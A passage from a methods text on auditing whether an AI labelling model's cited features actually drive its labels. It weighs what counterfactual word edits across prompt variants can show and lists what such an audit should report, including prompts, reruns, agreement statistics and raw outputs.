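The 98 posts on which M never changed its label are weaker evidence than the 80 on which it always changed it. The 98 show that the cited feature wasn't necessary under any variant. The label could still depend on the phrase "Love how" under A and on the word "again" under B, and only edits to those words would reveal this. Testing features one at a time also misses combinations, and *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* adds that this method can produce implausible items when features normally occur together.

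Finally, the design tests behaviour, so it leaves open how the model arrives at its labels internally.

### What to report

Dell and Rambachan end with a checklist for research that uses AI-generated variables. For this kind of audit, a shorter list covers the essentials:

- the model version, the full text of every prompt variant, the output order, the temperature and the number of runs
- how the auditor chose the posts, and each post's probability of selection
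- label disagreement between variants and between reruns, with alpha and the number of unreadable outputs
- the encoder, the rerun similarity, both floors, and $C$ with and without the same-label filter, together with the share of pairs that pass it
- the effect of each edit under each variant, next to the irrelevant edit, and the number of posts that respond alike
- intervals from resampling posts
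- the results of the human checks on edits and similarity scores, including how often the readers agreed
- which choices the auditor fixed in advance and which came later
- the edited posts and all raw outputs, so that others can repeat the analysis without querying the model again
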